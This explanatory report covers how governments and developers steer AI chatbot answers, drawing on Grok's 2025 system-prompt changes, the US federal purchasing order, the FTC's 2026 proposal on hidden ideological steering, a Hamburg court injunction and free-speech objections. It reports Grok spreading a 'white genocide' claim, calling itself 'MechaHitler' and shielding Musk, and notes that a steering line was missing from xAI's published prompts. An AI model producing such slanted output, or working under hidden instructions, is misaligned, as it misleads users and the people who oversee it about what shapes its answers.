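# Government-Ordered Changes to AI Outputs: Accuracy Standards or Political Manipulation

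## How governments can change what an AI model says

A government-ordered change to AI outputs, or ordered change, is a change in a model's answers that a developer makes because a government requires it by law, contract, court order or threat. United States agencies now have instructions to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A Hamburg court has barred the company behind the chatbot Grok from spreading a false claim about a campaign group's funding. China sets political limits on AI outputs by regulation. Governments mostly describe their demands as accuracy, fairness or public order, while critics of each demand call it political control. Knowing how a model comes to give one answer rather than another helps in judging these disputes, because a developer has to carry out an order with the same methods it already uses to shape the model's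 answers.

### Where a model's answers come from

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, when the developer runs an enormous body of text through it and adjusts it until the predictions improve. Somebody has to select that text, so human choices shape the model from the start. Its output reflects how people write, not necessarily what is true. In a joint comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, the American advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) add that a pretrained model is not much use on its own. It can behave strangely and may keep producing text past the end of an answer.

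In the second stage of training, called post-training, the developer's staff fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then on ratings. People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Developers also use other AI models as raters. These models follow written guidelines, so much of the judgement rests with whoever wrote the guidelines. Both methods build somebody's preferences into the model. The three groups point out that even a perfectly representative panel of raters would not remove this problem, because it would still pass on the norms of one society at one moment.

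Developers can change the instructions and software around a model more easily than the model itself. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining anything. Filters are separate programs that screen requests or draft answers and block those they flag. Refusals can come from a filter or from post-training. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, so outsiders can influence the answers by changing what is online. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that after Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature, added a question-and-answer page to his campaign website, a chatbot that had recommended his opponent recommended him instead. Caucus AI, a company that studies such effects, found that new text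 on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer.

Steering means any deliberate shaping of a model's answers by training, instructions or filters, whoever asks for it. By that definition, every publicly released model has been steered. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, calls this "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down". Both the firm and the advocacy groups were arguing against an FTC proposal, but the engineering they describe is ordinary and does not depend on their side of the argument. A government order therefore replaces one set of design choices with another, and some sets plainly produce more false answers than others.

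Steering also differs from ordinary error. A model "hallucinates" when it produces a false statement that nobody designed it to produce, because a sentence can sound likely without being true. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, researchers at the British think-tank Demos asked several chatbots questions about the vote. The Straits Times reported that more than a third of the answers were inaccurate. Some included made-up candidates and financial scandals. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, the FTC's proposal targets deliberate design, not errors of this kind.

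The line between error and deliberate steering is not entirely clean. ZwillGen gives the example of a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but often fails when asked to name her son. How often such a gap produces a wrong name rather than "I don't know" depends on a threshold the developer sets, and a stricter threshold also blocks some correct answers. Developers therefore partly choose the error rate, even if they don't choose any particular error. A false sentence also looks the same whether it came from error or steering, so proving steering requires evidence of the developer's instructions, training or purposes, or a pattern across many answers.

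### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. Its system prompt changed repeatedly during 2025, often in public. xAI or its employees made these changes without a government order, but the changes show how little text it takes to alter a chatbot's political answers.

xAI attributed the first two episodes to individuals. In February, someone changed the prompt in a way that shielded Musk from claims about misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a new employee from OpenAI who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", The Decoder (2025) reported. Early on 14 May, a staff member added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. According to Neowin (2025), the company did not name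 the person responsible but began publishing Grok's system prompts.

The summer's changes to Grok were company policy. In June a user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence in America tended to be more deadly. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July xAI added new instructions. One was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Another was not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if Grok could substantiate them.

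To measure the effect of system prompts, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the successive prompts that xAI had used. Keeping the questions the same while changing the prompts comes close to isolating the prompts' effect. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives some of the results. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite" on 8 July and at two by 11 July.

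A prompt is an imprecise way to change a model's answers, though. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). The Times also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the added instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt caused the slant, but it is no evidence that the business version is unsteered, because that version had also been through post-training.

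On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update had revived old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its engineers removed lines one at a time to see which mattered and identified three, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, one to match the tone of the post, and one to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Only the first is political. The other two did harm because they led Grok to echo whatever was already in the thread.

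Willison then noticed that the sentence about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so the published prompts had not shown users everything that was steering the answers. Some changes leave no prompt to inspect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 was more willing than the earlier Grok 3 to take a position on abortion with conservative users. According to the study, outsiders cannot observe whether xAI intended this change or whether it was a side effect of other training. They also could not tell whether a government had asked for it.

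### Five ways a government reaches the answers

Purchasing conditions are, at least on paper, the gentlest way for a government to change what an AI model says. They bind companies that want to sell to the state, and they apply when an agency signs or renews a contract. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memo to federal agencies, covers any language model they procure, except those in national security systems and those obtained under a free open-source licence. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the White House executive order behind the memo, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the vendor then pays the cost of taking the model out of service. The Department of Energy (2026) turned the memo into mandatory purchasing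 policy across the department in May 2026.

Agencies buying a model under this route must ask the vendor for model documentation and a way to complain about biased outputs. They may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The public has no matching right to this information. If a vendor finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two, private users may get the government's version without knowing it.

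Consumer-deception law reaches further, to any company that markets a chatbot to the public. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act covers claims, omissions and practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something that matters to their decisions. A violation usually leads first to an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order. In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying this rule to undisclosed ideological steering. Under the proposal, a company could keep its design if it told users about it clearly and persistently, so this would be the most visible of the five routes if it worked as written. Courts elsewhere already apply the same kind of law to plain falsehoods. In May 2026 a German court held that a company had engaged in an unlawful commercial practice when its chatbot gave out false medical specialist titles, and rejected the defence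 that the company was not responsible for what the chatbot produced (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*).

A legislature can also pass a law that directly regulates AI content or discrimination. Such a law binds the AI developers or users it names, and may apply to a forbidden subject, an unequal result or a missing notice. Penalties also vary widely. Colorado's revised AI law is a mild example. According to PPC Land, it gives people rights when automated systems make decisions about them and lets the state attorney general seek up to $20,000 per violation. Anyone can read a statute, but its effect on a given answer is harder to see, especially when the model leaves out a fact instead of refusing to answer.

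Court orders are the narrowest instrument. They bind the defendant and cover particular words, usually after a complaint from someone the statement harmed. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X listed German institutions that supposedly depended on state money, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any. On 23 September, the Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg (2025)) prohibited xAI from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account, even though a machine had written it, and that users would give Grok's claims extra weight because Grok advertised them as fact-based.

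The court did not investigate Campact's accounts. xAI bore the burden of proof and submitted nothing, so the court treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of the case (Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*). A preliminary order of this sort can rest on one side's silence. When journalists at the German technology site heise tried Grok afterwards, it answered correctly that taxes do not fund Campact, and it mentioned the injunction only when they asked (heise's *LG Hamburg*). Grok also said it adjusts its answers to the law, but a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, and it may simply have found the news coverage.

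The remaining method is informal pressure, in which an official uses threats or inquiries, without a formal order, to change what a private party says. American lawyers call this jawboning. It is not legally binding, but a company that displeases an official may fear an investigation or a lost contract. Users don't see the pressure, and there may be no document for a court to review. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC's proposal would have this effect, because its vague wording gives companies a reason to adjust their models before anyone accuses them of anything. This is a forecast rather than a recorded case, but it is at least plausible because the proposal does not define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

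### What kind of answer the order touches

Governments can use the same route to order very different changes, and the content of the order matters a great deal. Some answers are factual claims that can be checked. For example, a person of any politics could use the accounts to determine whether Campact receives federal money. Accuracy, meaning agreement with facts that can be checked independently of the person judging, clearly applies to such answers.

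Predictions about people are harder to check. When a system scores a job applicant or a borrower, the outcome it predicts has not happened yet. Its accuracy has to be measured across many scores, and a system that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for one group. ZwillGen cites early facial recognition, which worked well on white men and worse on women and people with darker skin. Facial recognition identifies people rather than predicting what they will do, but it shows the same pattern. One of the main disputes between federal and state authorities is whether correcting such a gap makes a system more or less accurate.

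Some questions call for contested political judgements. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Historical records can't settle which answer is right, so a government order to answer accurately would in practice require the model to give somebody's opinion.

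Many disputed questions mix fact and judgement. Grok's two seemingly opposite answers on political violence could both be true, because one is about how deadly the attacks were and the other about how many there were. The facts in each answer can be checked, but choosing which measure to use is a judgement. An order about "accuracy" can start by covering the facts and end up covering that choice, even if its wording stays the same.

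### How the parties put the question

The FTC (2026), acting on President Trump's instructions, asks whether companies are manipulating their systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy". Trump's executive order of December 2025 refers to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". This wording implies that a model's output is truthful until someone tampers with it.

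In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue on civil-liberties grounds that the government should not "install itself as the arbiter of truth", even if it is right. Consumer advocate Odette Williamson says in the National Consumer Law Center's statement *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that testing AI systems and removing bias makes them "more accurate, not less". On her view, a state that demands such corrections is asking for accuracy, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is obstructing that effort by objecting.

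The main dates are these:

- July 2025: xAI rewrites Grok's system prompt several times, and its political answers shift.
- 23 July 2025: President Trump signs the order on federal purchases of language models.
- 23 September 2025: the Hamburg court issues its injunction against xAI.
- 11 December 2025: the White House budget office tells agencies how to apply the purchasing order, and Trump signs a second order, directed at state AI laws.
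- 9 May 2026: Colorado's House passes the bill that replaces the state's original AI law.
- 28 May 2026: a Munich court holds Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries.
- 1 July 2026: the FTC releases its proposal on the "suppression of accuracy".
- 1 January 2027: Colorado's revised law takes effect.

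## The case for requiring truthful and neutral AI

President Trump's administration has made its case mainly in two documents. In July 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat hidden ideological steering as consumer deception. Both rest on the premise that a company which quietly builds a political aim into a model is selling something other than what its customers think they are buying. Few people would dispute this premise, but it is hard to decide which aims count as political and to prove that a company hid one.

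### The incidents behind the purchasing order

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319) lists three incidents. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anybody, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no companies, but the pictures match a February 2024 episode, after which Google suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people.

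The inaccurate pictures of historical figures are the administration's one very good example of steering that damaged accuracy. People of any politics can see the mistake in a picture that gets George Washington's appearance wrong. Refusing a request about white people while granting it for others is unequal treatment rather than inaccuracy, and anyone can check for it by submitting both requests. The answer about nuclear war is a moral judgement that most people would find absurd, but no record could show it to be false.

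Trump says the model produced the pictures because its developer trained it to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. DEI usually means programmes to widen the representation of disadvantaged groups. The order defines it more broadly for AI, to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in outputs, and discriminating on either ground. It also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Almost everyone opposes distorting facts, but incorporating a concept is much vaguer, since a model that explains what psychologists mean by unconscious bias has in some sense incorporated it. The most reasonable reading is that the order targets models whose answers assume such a theory is true when the user asked about something else.

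Trump relies here on the government's role as a buyer, not on a general power over AI answers. He writes that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work, but that as a buyer it has an obligation to avoid models that sacrifice truth to an agenda. This position is strong, partly because any buyer may specify what it wants. A civil servant who asks a model to summarise thousands of letters about a proposed rule will probably act on the summary, and usually can't see what the developer told the model to emphasise. Voters can remove the politicians responsible for the rule, but not the developer's staff, whose preferences may have shaped it.

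### Two principles and an exception

Under the order, agencies may buy only models developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles. The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

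The exception lets a model write a one-sided brief if an official asks for the best arguments against a carbon tax. It would break the principle if its developer had secretly instructed it to include those arguments in an ordinary explanation of how carbon taxes work. The exception also covers "readily accessible" judgements, which the user did not ask for but can easily discover. Trump directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, test results or similar documents. A vendor can therefore leave strong political views in its model and still qualify, as long as it is open about them.

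Neutrality in this sense is closer to a disclosure rule than to a ban on opinions. The truthfulness requirement has no exception for disclosure, so a developer cannot excuse a false answer to a factual question by publishing the instruction that produced it. The word "intentionally" also limits the ban on encoding judgements. If a model leans one way because of the text it learned from, and nobody chose that result, it would not breach this ban, though it might still breach the broader requirement that models be neutral.

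It is less clear who must be able to see a disclosed judgement. The order refers to the end user, but vendors give most of their documents to an agency's purchasing staff, and the caseworker using the AI may never read them.

### What agencies ask of vendors

The order gave the budget office 120 days to issue guidance. Its director, Vought, signed memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, about three weeks late. The memo's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", so as written it applies to dogmas of any kind. The memo is therefore more even-handed than the order, although the order's wording still stands.

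The memo covers models built into other software, but not a chatbot that a contractor uses for its own administrative work. The order's best example comes from image generators, yet the order defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses, which leaves out image generators. Vought partly addresses this by asking agencies to use the same guidance for image and voice tools "where practicable".

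Every solicitation must ask the vendor for four things:

- its acceptable use policy, which separates proper from improper uses of the product
- the summary "cards" that describe a model's training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or guides for the people who will use it
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Developers typically write most of this material anyway, so the minimum should cost a large company little. An agency may ask for more if the planned use seems to call for it, as Vought suggests chatbots serving the public might. It can ask about the system prompt and filters, what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, and whether and where any training took place abroad. It can ask how the system prompt tells the model to handle questions on which reliable information is incomplete or open to interpretation. It can also request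 the results of bias tests and the method behind them. Vought's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, in which a tester typically makes matching requests from opposite sides and compares the answers. Companies that resell someone else's model may have to disclose any filters, instructions or extra training they added.

Vought also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, such as model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Agencies should also consider that a reseller may depend on the original developer for information, and they should fit the principles to the task. Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

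The contract terms make these requests enforceable. Agencies had to include terms on the principles in new solicitations as soon as Vought issued the memo. They should also amend existing contracts where they can, at the latest before using an option to extend them. Each contract should make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which gives the agency firmer grounds for ending it over a breach. The order first gives the vendor a reasonable period to fix the breach, so a company should not lose its contract over one bad answer.

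Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased outputs. The Department of Energy's mandatory policy dates from May 2026, two months after the deadline. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, was to develop sample contract terms on AI transparency, and Vought promised to share them with agencies "when available". The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

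Vought does not set a score that a model must reach. Each agency collects documents and test results and decides whether they are good enough. Supporters can fairly say that this leaves vendors plenty of freedom, in keeping with the order's warning against "over-prescription". But two agencies could disagree about the same results, and a vendor cannot know beforehand which measure of neutrality an agency will use.

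### From federal purchasing to consumer deception

The purchasing rules do not directly help people outside government. On the day Vought issued his memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how its power over deceptive practices applies to AI models. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) recounts that he wanted the FTC to explain how that power would displace state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. He singled out Colorado's AI law, which he said could "force AI models to produce false results". The original target was state legislation, but the FTC's theory also covers choices companies make on their own.

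The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, six days after its release. The FTC had already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which had said its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. The new proposal differs from those earlier actions, which largely concerned claims about capabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Under the proposal, a company could face FTC action over the objectives it built into a model, even if the model is as capable as advertised.

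The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. A final version would not bind companies as a regulation does. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) says a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, and calls the decision to seek public comment on one "curious". To punish anyone, the FTC would still have to bring a case and prove deception under existing law.

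### What companies promise and what users expect

The FTC argues that AI companies have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It cites their marketing as evidence, including, according to PPC Land, Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". This argument does not require a company to have guaranteed accuracy, because deception law considers the overall impression on a reasonable customer, and the impression here is of a product that tries to get the answer right.

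Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, supports part of the proposal but thinks this step is too quick. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) points out that the FTC's own 1983 policy on deception does not penalise puffery, or boasts that ordinary customers do not take seriously. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" look a lot like puffery. If an advertisement does not make an implied promise reasonably clear, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that customers infer it. The FTC also has to find the promise in each company's own advertising, but it has combined slogans from several companies into one industry-wide promise. These are good objections to treating "thinking partner" as a promise, but they are weaker when a company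 calls its product accurate.

The FTC observes that people consult AI about education, health, money and personal relationships, and that they have learned to trust it. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency assumes consumers expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. The FTC's main statistic, from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, is that users accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time.

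The figure shows that people rely on AI answers but, as Sayyed notes, it does not show what they think the developer trained the model to do. A person might accept an answer without checking it while expecting the model to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The FTC partly concedes this, acknowledging that AI systems probably pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect them to. The statistic still has some value, because hidden steering would do more harm if almost nobody checks the answers. But a survey asking people what they believe chatbots are designed to do would be much better evidence.

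### Why hidden steering misleads

The FTC bases its central claim on what AI companies promise and what users expect. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency as saying that companies are likely to deceive users if they steer outputs toward "unexpected objectives", and away from those users set or reasonably expect, without adequate disclosure. The agency's best-known example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

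Suppose a student asks how many women published in an eighteenth-century scientific journal, and the model gives an inflated number because its developer wants to make up for women's exclusion. The student has received a false answer from a product sold as accurate, and the developer has concealed the reason. Few people of any political view would defend this, and the objection to it is the strongest point in the administration's case.

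It is unclear whether any company has done this. Sayyed traces the FTC's factual basis to a single April 2026 Fox News article about remarks by an Anthropic employee, and notes that the agency expects much better support from advertisers. In inviting comments, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers for their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", which suggests that the agency was still looking for cases.

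Grok offers better examples of the conduct the FTC describes. A February 2025 change to its prompt shielded Musk, and a line in its July prompt was missing from the prompts xAI published. xAI blamed an employee for the February change, and a court would want to know what the company had told its customers. Still, giving undisclosed instructions to a chatbot sold as "truth-seeking" is close to what the FTC describes. The FTC's own illustrations, as Sayyed lists them, instead concern equity, historical injustices, the avoidance of unequal outcomes between groups and "left-wing ideology". A neutral version of the FTC's theory would cover Grok just as well.

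The FTC adds that a company's motive makes no difference, because customers are equally misled whether the company is seeking profit, giving in to public pressure, promoting its own views or obeying a state law. Sayyed agrees that this is settled law. But ignoring motive makes the theory very broad. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that companies could face trouble for training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. Many developers would describe such training as ordinary safety work, and some states want to require steps against discrimination.

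In a footnote quoted by the think-tank TechFreedom, which opposes the proposal, the agency admits that the line of what constitutes bias "may be difficult to draw", but says that making a system put "a singular ideological objective over all else" crosses it (Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), *Comments of TechFreedom*). Hardly any commercial chatbot is built this way, because nobody would want such a chatbot for everyday tasks. The likely cases are models in which a political aim is one influence among many, and the footnote gives no way to decide those.

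### Why it has to matter to the customer

A misleading practice violates Section 5 only if it is material, meaning it is likely to affect a consumer's decision. For AI answers, such decisions include which chatbot to use and whether to act on what it says. A woman who asks about a medical treatment would surely want to know if the developer had trained the model to favour one answer for political reasons.

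The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about central features, such as performance, health or safety, are material. Sayyed objects to extending this presumption to an implied promise across a whole industry, because the 1983 policy calls for "special caution" with some implied claims. He accepts that consumers may well care about a hidden agenda, but wants the FTC to prove that they do in each case, particularly where the steering affects only a few contested topics. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to write code may not care about its answers on abortion.

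Sayyed also notes that the 1983 policy gives the FTC less reason to intervene when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because disappointed customers leave. Many chatbots are cheap, people use them daily, and outsiders often compare them in public. But competition is poor at correcting a slant that users can't see. Sayyed acknowledges that some outputs are harder for consumers to evaluate than others, and a subtly selective account of a political dispute is surely among the hardest.

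### Why honest mistakes are exempt

The FTC's theory excludes ordinary hallucinations, although a company could still break the law by misleading people about how often they happen. The theory rests on the promise that a system is designed to give the best answer. Hallucinations don't break that promise, but designing the system to pursue a different goal does. Sayyed calls this exclusion a sensible limit and wants the final statement to expand it so that ordinary safety training and balancing several goals are clearly lawful.

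The limit is harder to apply than it looks. A company that accepts more wrong answers in exchange for fewer refusals has made a design choice, and perhaps a commercial one, but not an ideological one. Users may still not expect that tradeoff.

The FTC also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the US Constitution does not protect. Sayyed finds no basis for these exemptions in the deception theory. An undisclosed safety refusal also denies a user what she asked for because of a goal the developer did not mention. The FTC could reply that people expect a chatbot to refuse to help with crimes, and that they don't expect it to rewrite history. That is probably true, but the agency would need evidence of what people expect, as it would for its claims about ideology.

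### What a company would have to disclose

Under the proposal, a company can keep an unusual objective if it tells people about it, for example by stating that its system is designed to "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither would a single notice that later advertising contradicts, since consumer law has long held that accurate small print does not correct a misleading headline. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Arnold & Porter add that the notice may have to reach people who never chose the product, such as employees whose company uses the system on them.

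The best answer to the charge that the government wants to dictate political answers is that a company could still sell an openly progressive or openly conservative chatbot, and customers could decide whether they wanted one. If critics object on First Amendment grounds, Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgement.

In practice, companies may be less free to choose between disclosure and changing the model. Few would want a permanent notice on their chatbot saying that it puts other goals ahead of the user's, so many would change the model instead. Companies also don't know what wording would satisfy the FTC. Steptoe finds little guidance on this, and Arnold & Porter ask whether it would be enough to say that outputs comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. Sayyed would protect any accurate, factual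 description that a company writes in its own words, because the constitutional problem arises if the FTC makes a company call its own design ideological.

### Supporters' comments

Some supporters see the proposal mainly as a right to information. In the Fox News opinion piece *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left*, Elliot (2026) welcomes the use of consumer law against undisclosed bias and warns that left-leaning models could influence voters on a large scale. The worry about scale applies to bias in any direction. Readers usually know a newspaper's politics, while a chatbot answers each person privately and in the same confident tone on every subject.

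About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 60% read the AI summaries in search results, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute concerned with national security. People who see such a summary click on one of its sources only about 1% of the time.

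FDD calls the proposal "an important step" but wants it to cover foreign governments too. It is concerned about "model grooming", in which a state publishes large amounts of free text so that AI models will learn from it or find it when they search the web. An FDD study found that state-aligned media were over-represented in American models' answers about international conflicts. FDD says this is because state outlets publish a great deal, don't charge readers, and share their articles widely. It asks the FTC to require a label when an answer relies heavily on an adversarial government's material. It also wants guidance encouraging developers to keep records of their main data sources to support their claims of accuracy.

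This would change the theory considerably. The FTC's proposal covers what a developer deliberately designs, and no American developer chose to favour Russian state media. A slant absorbed from the web looks much more like an honest error. FDD responds that a company that advertises reliability misleads people if it leaves out where its answers come from. One advantage of such a label is that anyone can check where a text was published without deciding whether it is true. But someone, most likely the US government, would still have to decide which governments count as adversarial.

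Sayyed would narrow the proposal instead. He agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions "deserve to know" when its designers had other aims. His version would apply to every undisclosed objective, whatever its politics, but only where the FTC had evidence of what customers expected. It would cover only what can be verified, such as whether a model followed a stated limit, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. It would exclude advice about a marriage, a persuasive essay and a judgement on a disputed historical question, since the FTC cannot establish as fact what the best answer would have been. He would drop the claim that federal law displaces state AI laws, and say only that obeying a state law is no defence to deceiving customers.

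A rule like that would be much easier to defend than the FTC's draft, but it would do less of what the administration wants, because most of the political answers that annoy people are judgements that nobody can verify. Sayyed suggests that before finalising anything, the FTC should find out what companies actually promise, what consumers expect and whether the suspected steering happens. The FTC can legally demand this information. PPC Land reported that in September 2025 the agency ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices in an inquiry about children. A similar order about political steering could ask for the training guidelines and internal instructions that outsiders cannot see.

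## The case that government should not decide what AI may say

The groups that opposed the FTC's proposal in July 2026 rarely campaign on the same side. Civil-liberties organisations such as the ACLU and EFF often want regulators to be tougher on technology companies, while free-market institutes such as Cato, R Street and TechFreedom usually want regulators to leave companies alone. Most of them accept that the FTC should act when a developer cheats its customers. They object to a federal official deciding whether an answer is too ideological. They believe the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech from government interference, forbids this even when the official is right about the answer, whichever party holds office.

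### What the First Amendment forbids

Viewpoint discrimination occurs when a government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. If a city bans anti-war posters in shop windows but allows other political posters, its rule depends on viewpoint, and courts almost never allow that. Courts are also suspicious of a ban on all political posters, which depends on the subject of the poster. They usually apply "strict scrutiny" to a rule that depends on what somebody said. Few rules survive this test, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for the rule and to restrict no more speech than necessary.

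Compelled speech is expression that a government forces a private speaker to make. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not make children salute the flag. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Supporters of the law argued that a few owners had come to control what the public read. The Court took this worry seriously but did not let the state address it by telling newspapers what to print. The same worry applies to AI, because only a few companies make the leading chatbots.

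A prior restraint, such as a licensing requirement or an injunction, stops speech before it reaches anyone instead of punishing it afterwards. Officials can impose one without formal power to ban speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned possible prosecution, and the police followed up with distributors. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship.

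Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC's proposal breaks all three rules. Their charge of prior restraint is much weaker than the other two. Nobody would need the FTC's permission to release a model, and the agency would have to prove its case in each instance. The groups cite *Bantam Books* to argue that a non-binding statement can still silence people in advance. In that case, however, the Rhode Island commission named particular books, while the FTC has so far described a type of conduct.

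### From a developer's choices to protected speech

The free-speech argument is that developers make editorial choices when they decide how a model should answer, that the First Amendment protects such choices, and that a rule against "ideological" answers depends on opinion.

The ACLU (2026) cites OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, as evidence of editorial choice. In a version from December 2025, OpenAI instructed its models not to respond with erotica or gore, and to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. A newspaper's standards editor might write similar rules. The libertarian Cato Institute adds the example of OpenAI reworking its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, which was a judgement about how to talk to people and involved no question of fact.

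In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that games are protected because they communicate ideas as books and films do, and that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. Games kept that protection even though players' choices affect what happens on the screen. So a chatbot's output does not lose protection merely because it comes from software, is part of a commercial product or responds to a user's input. But *Brown* doesn't settle who is speaking when a chatbot answers, because a game's writers usually write its dialogue, while nobody at an AI company has written or even seen most of the sentences its model produces.

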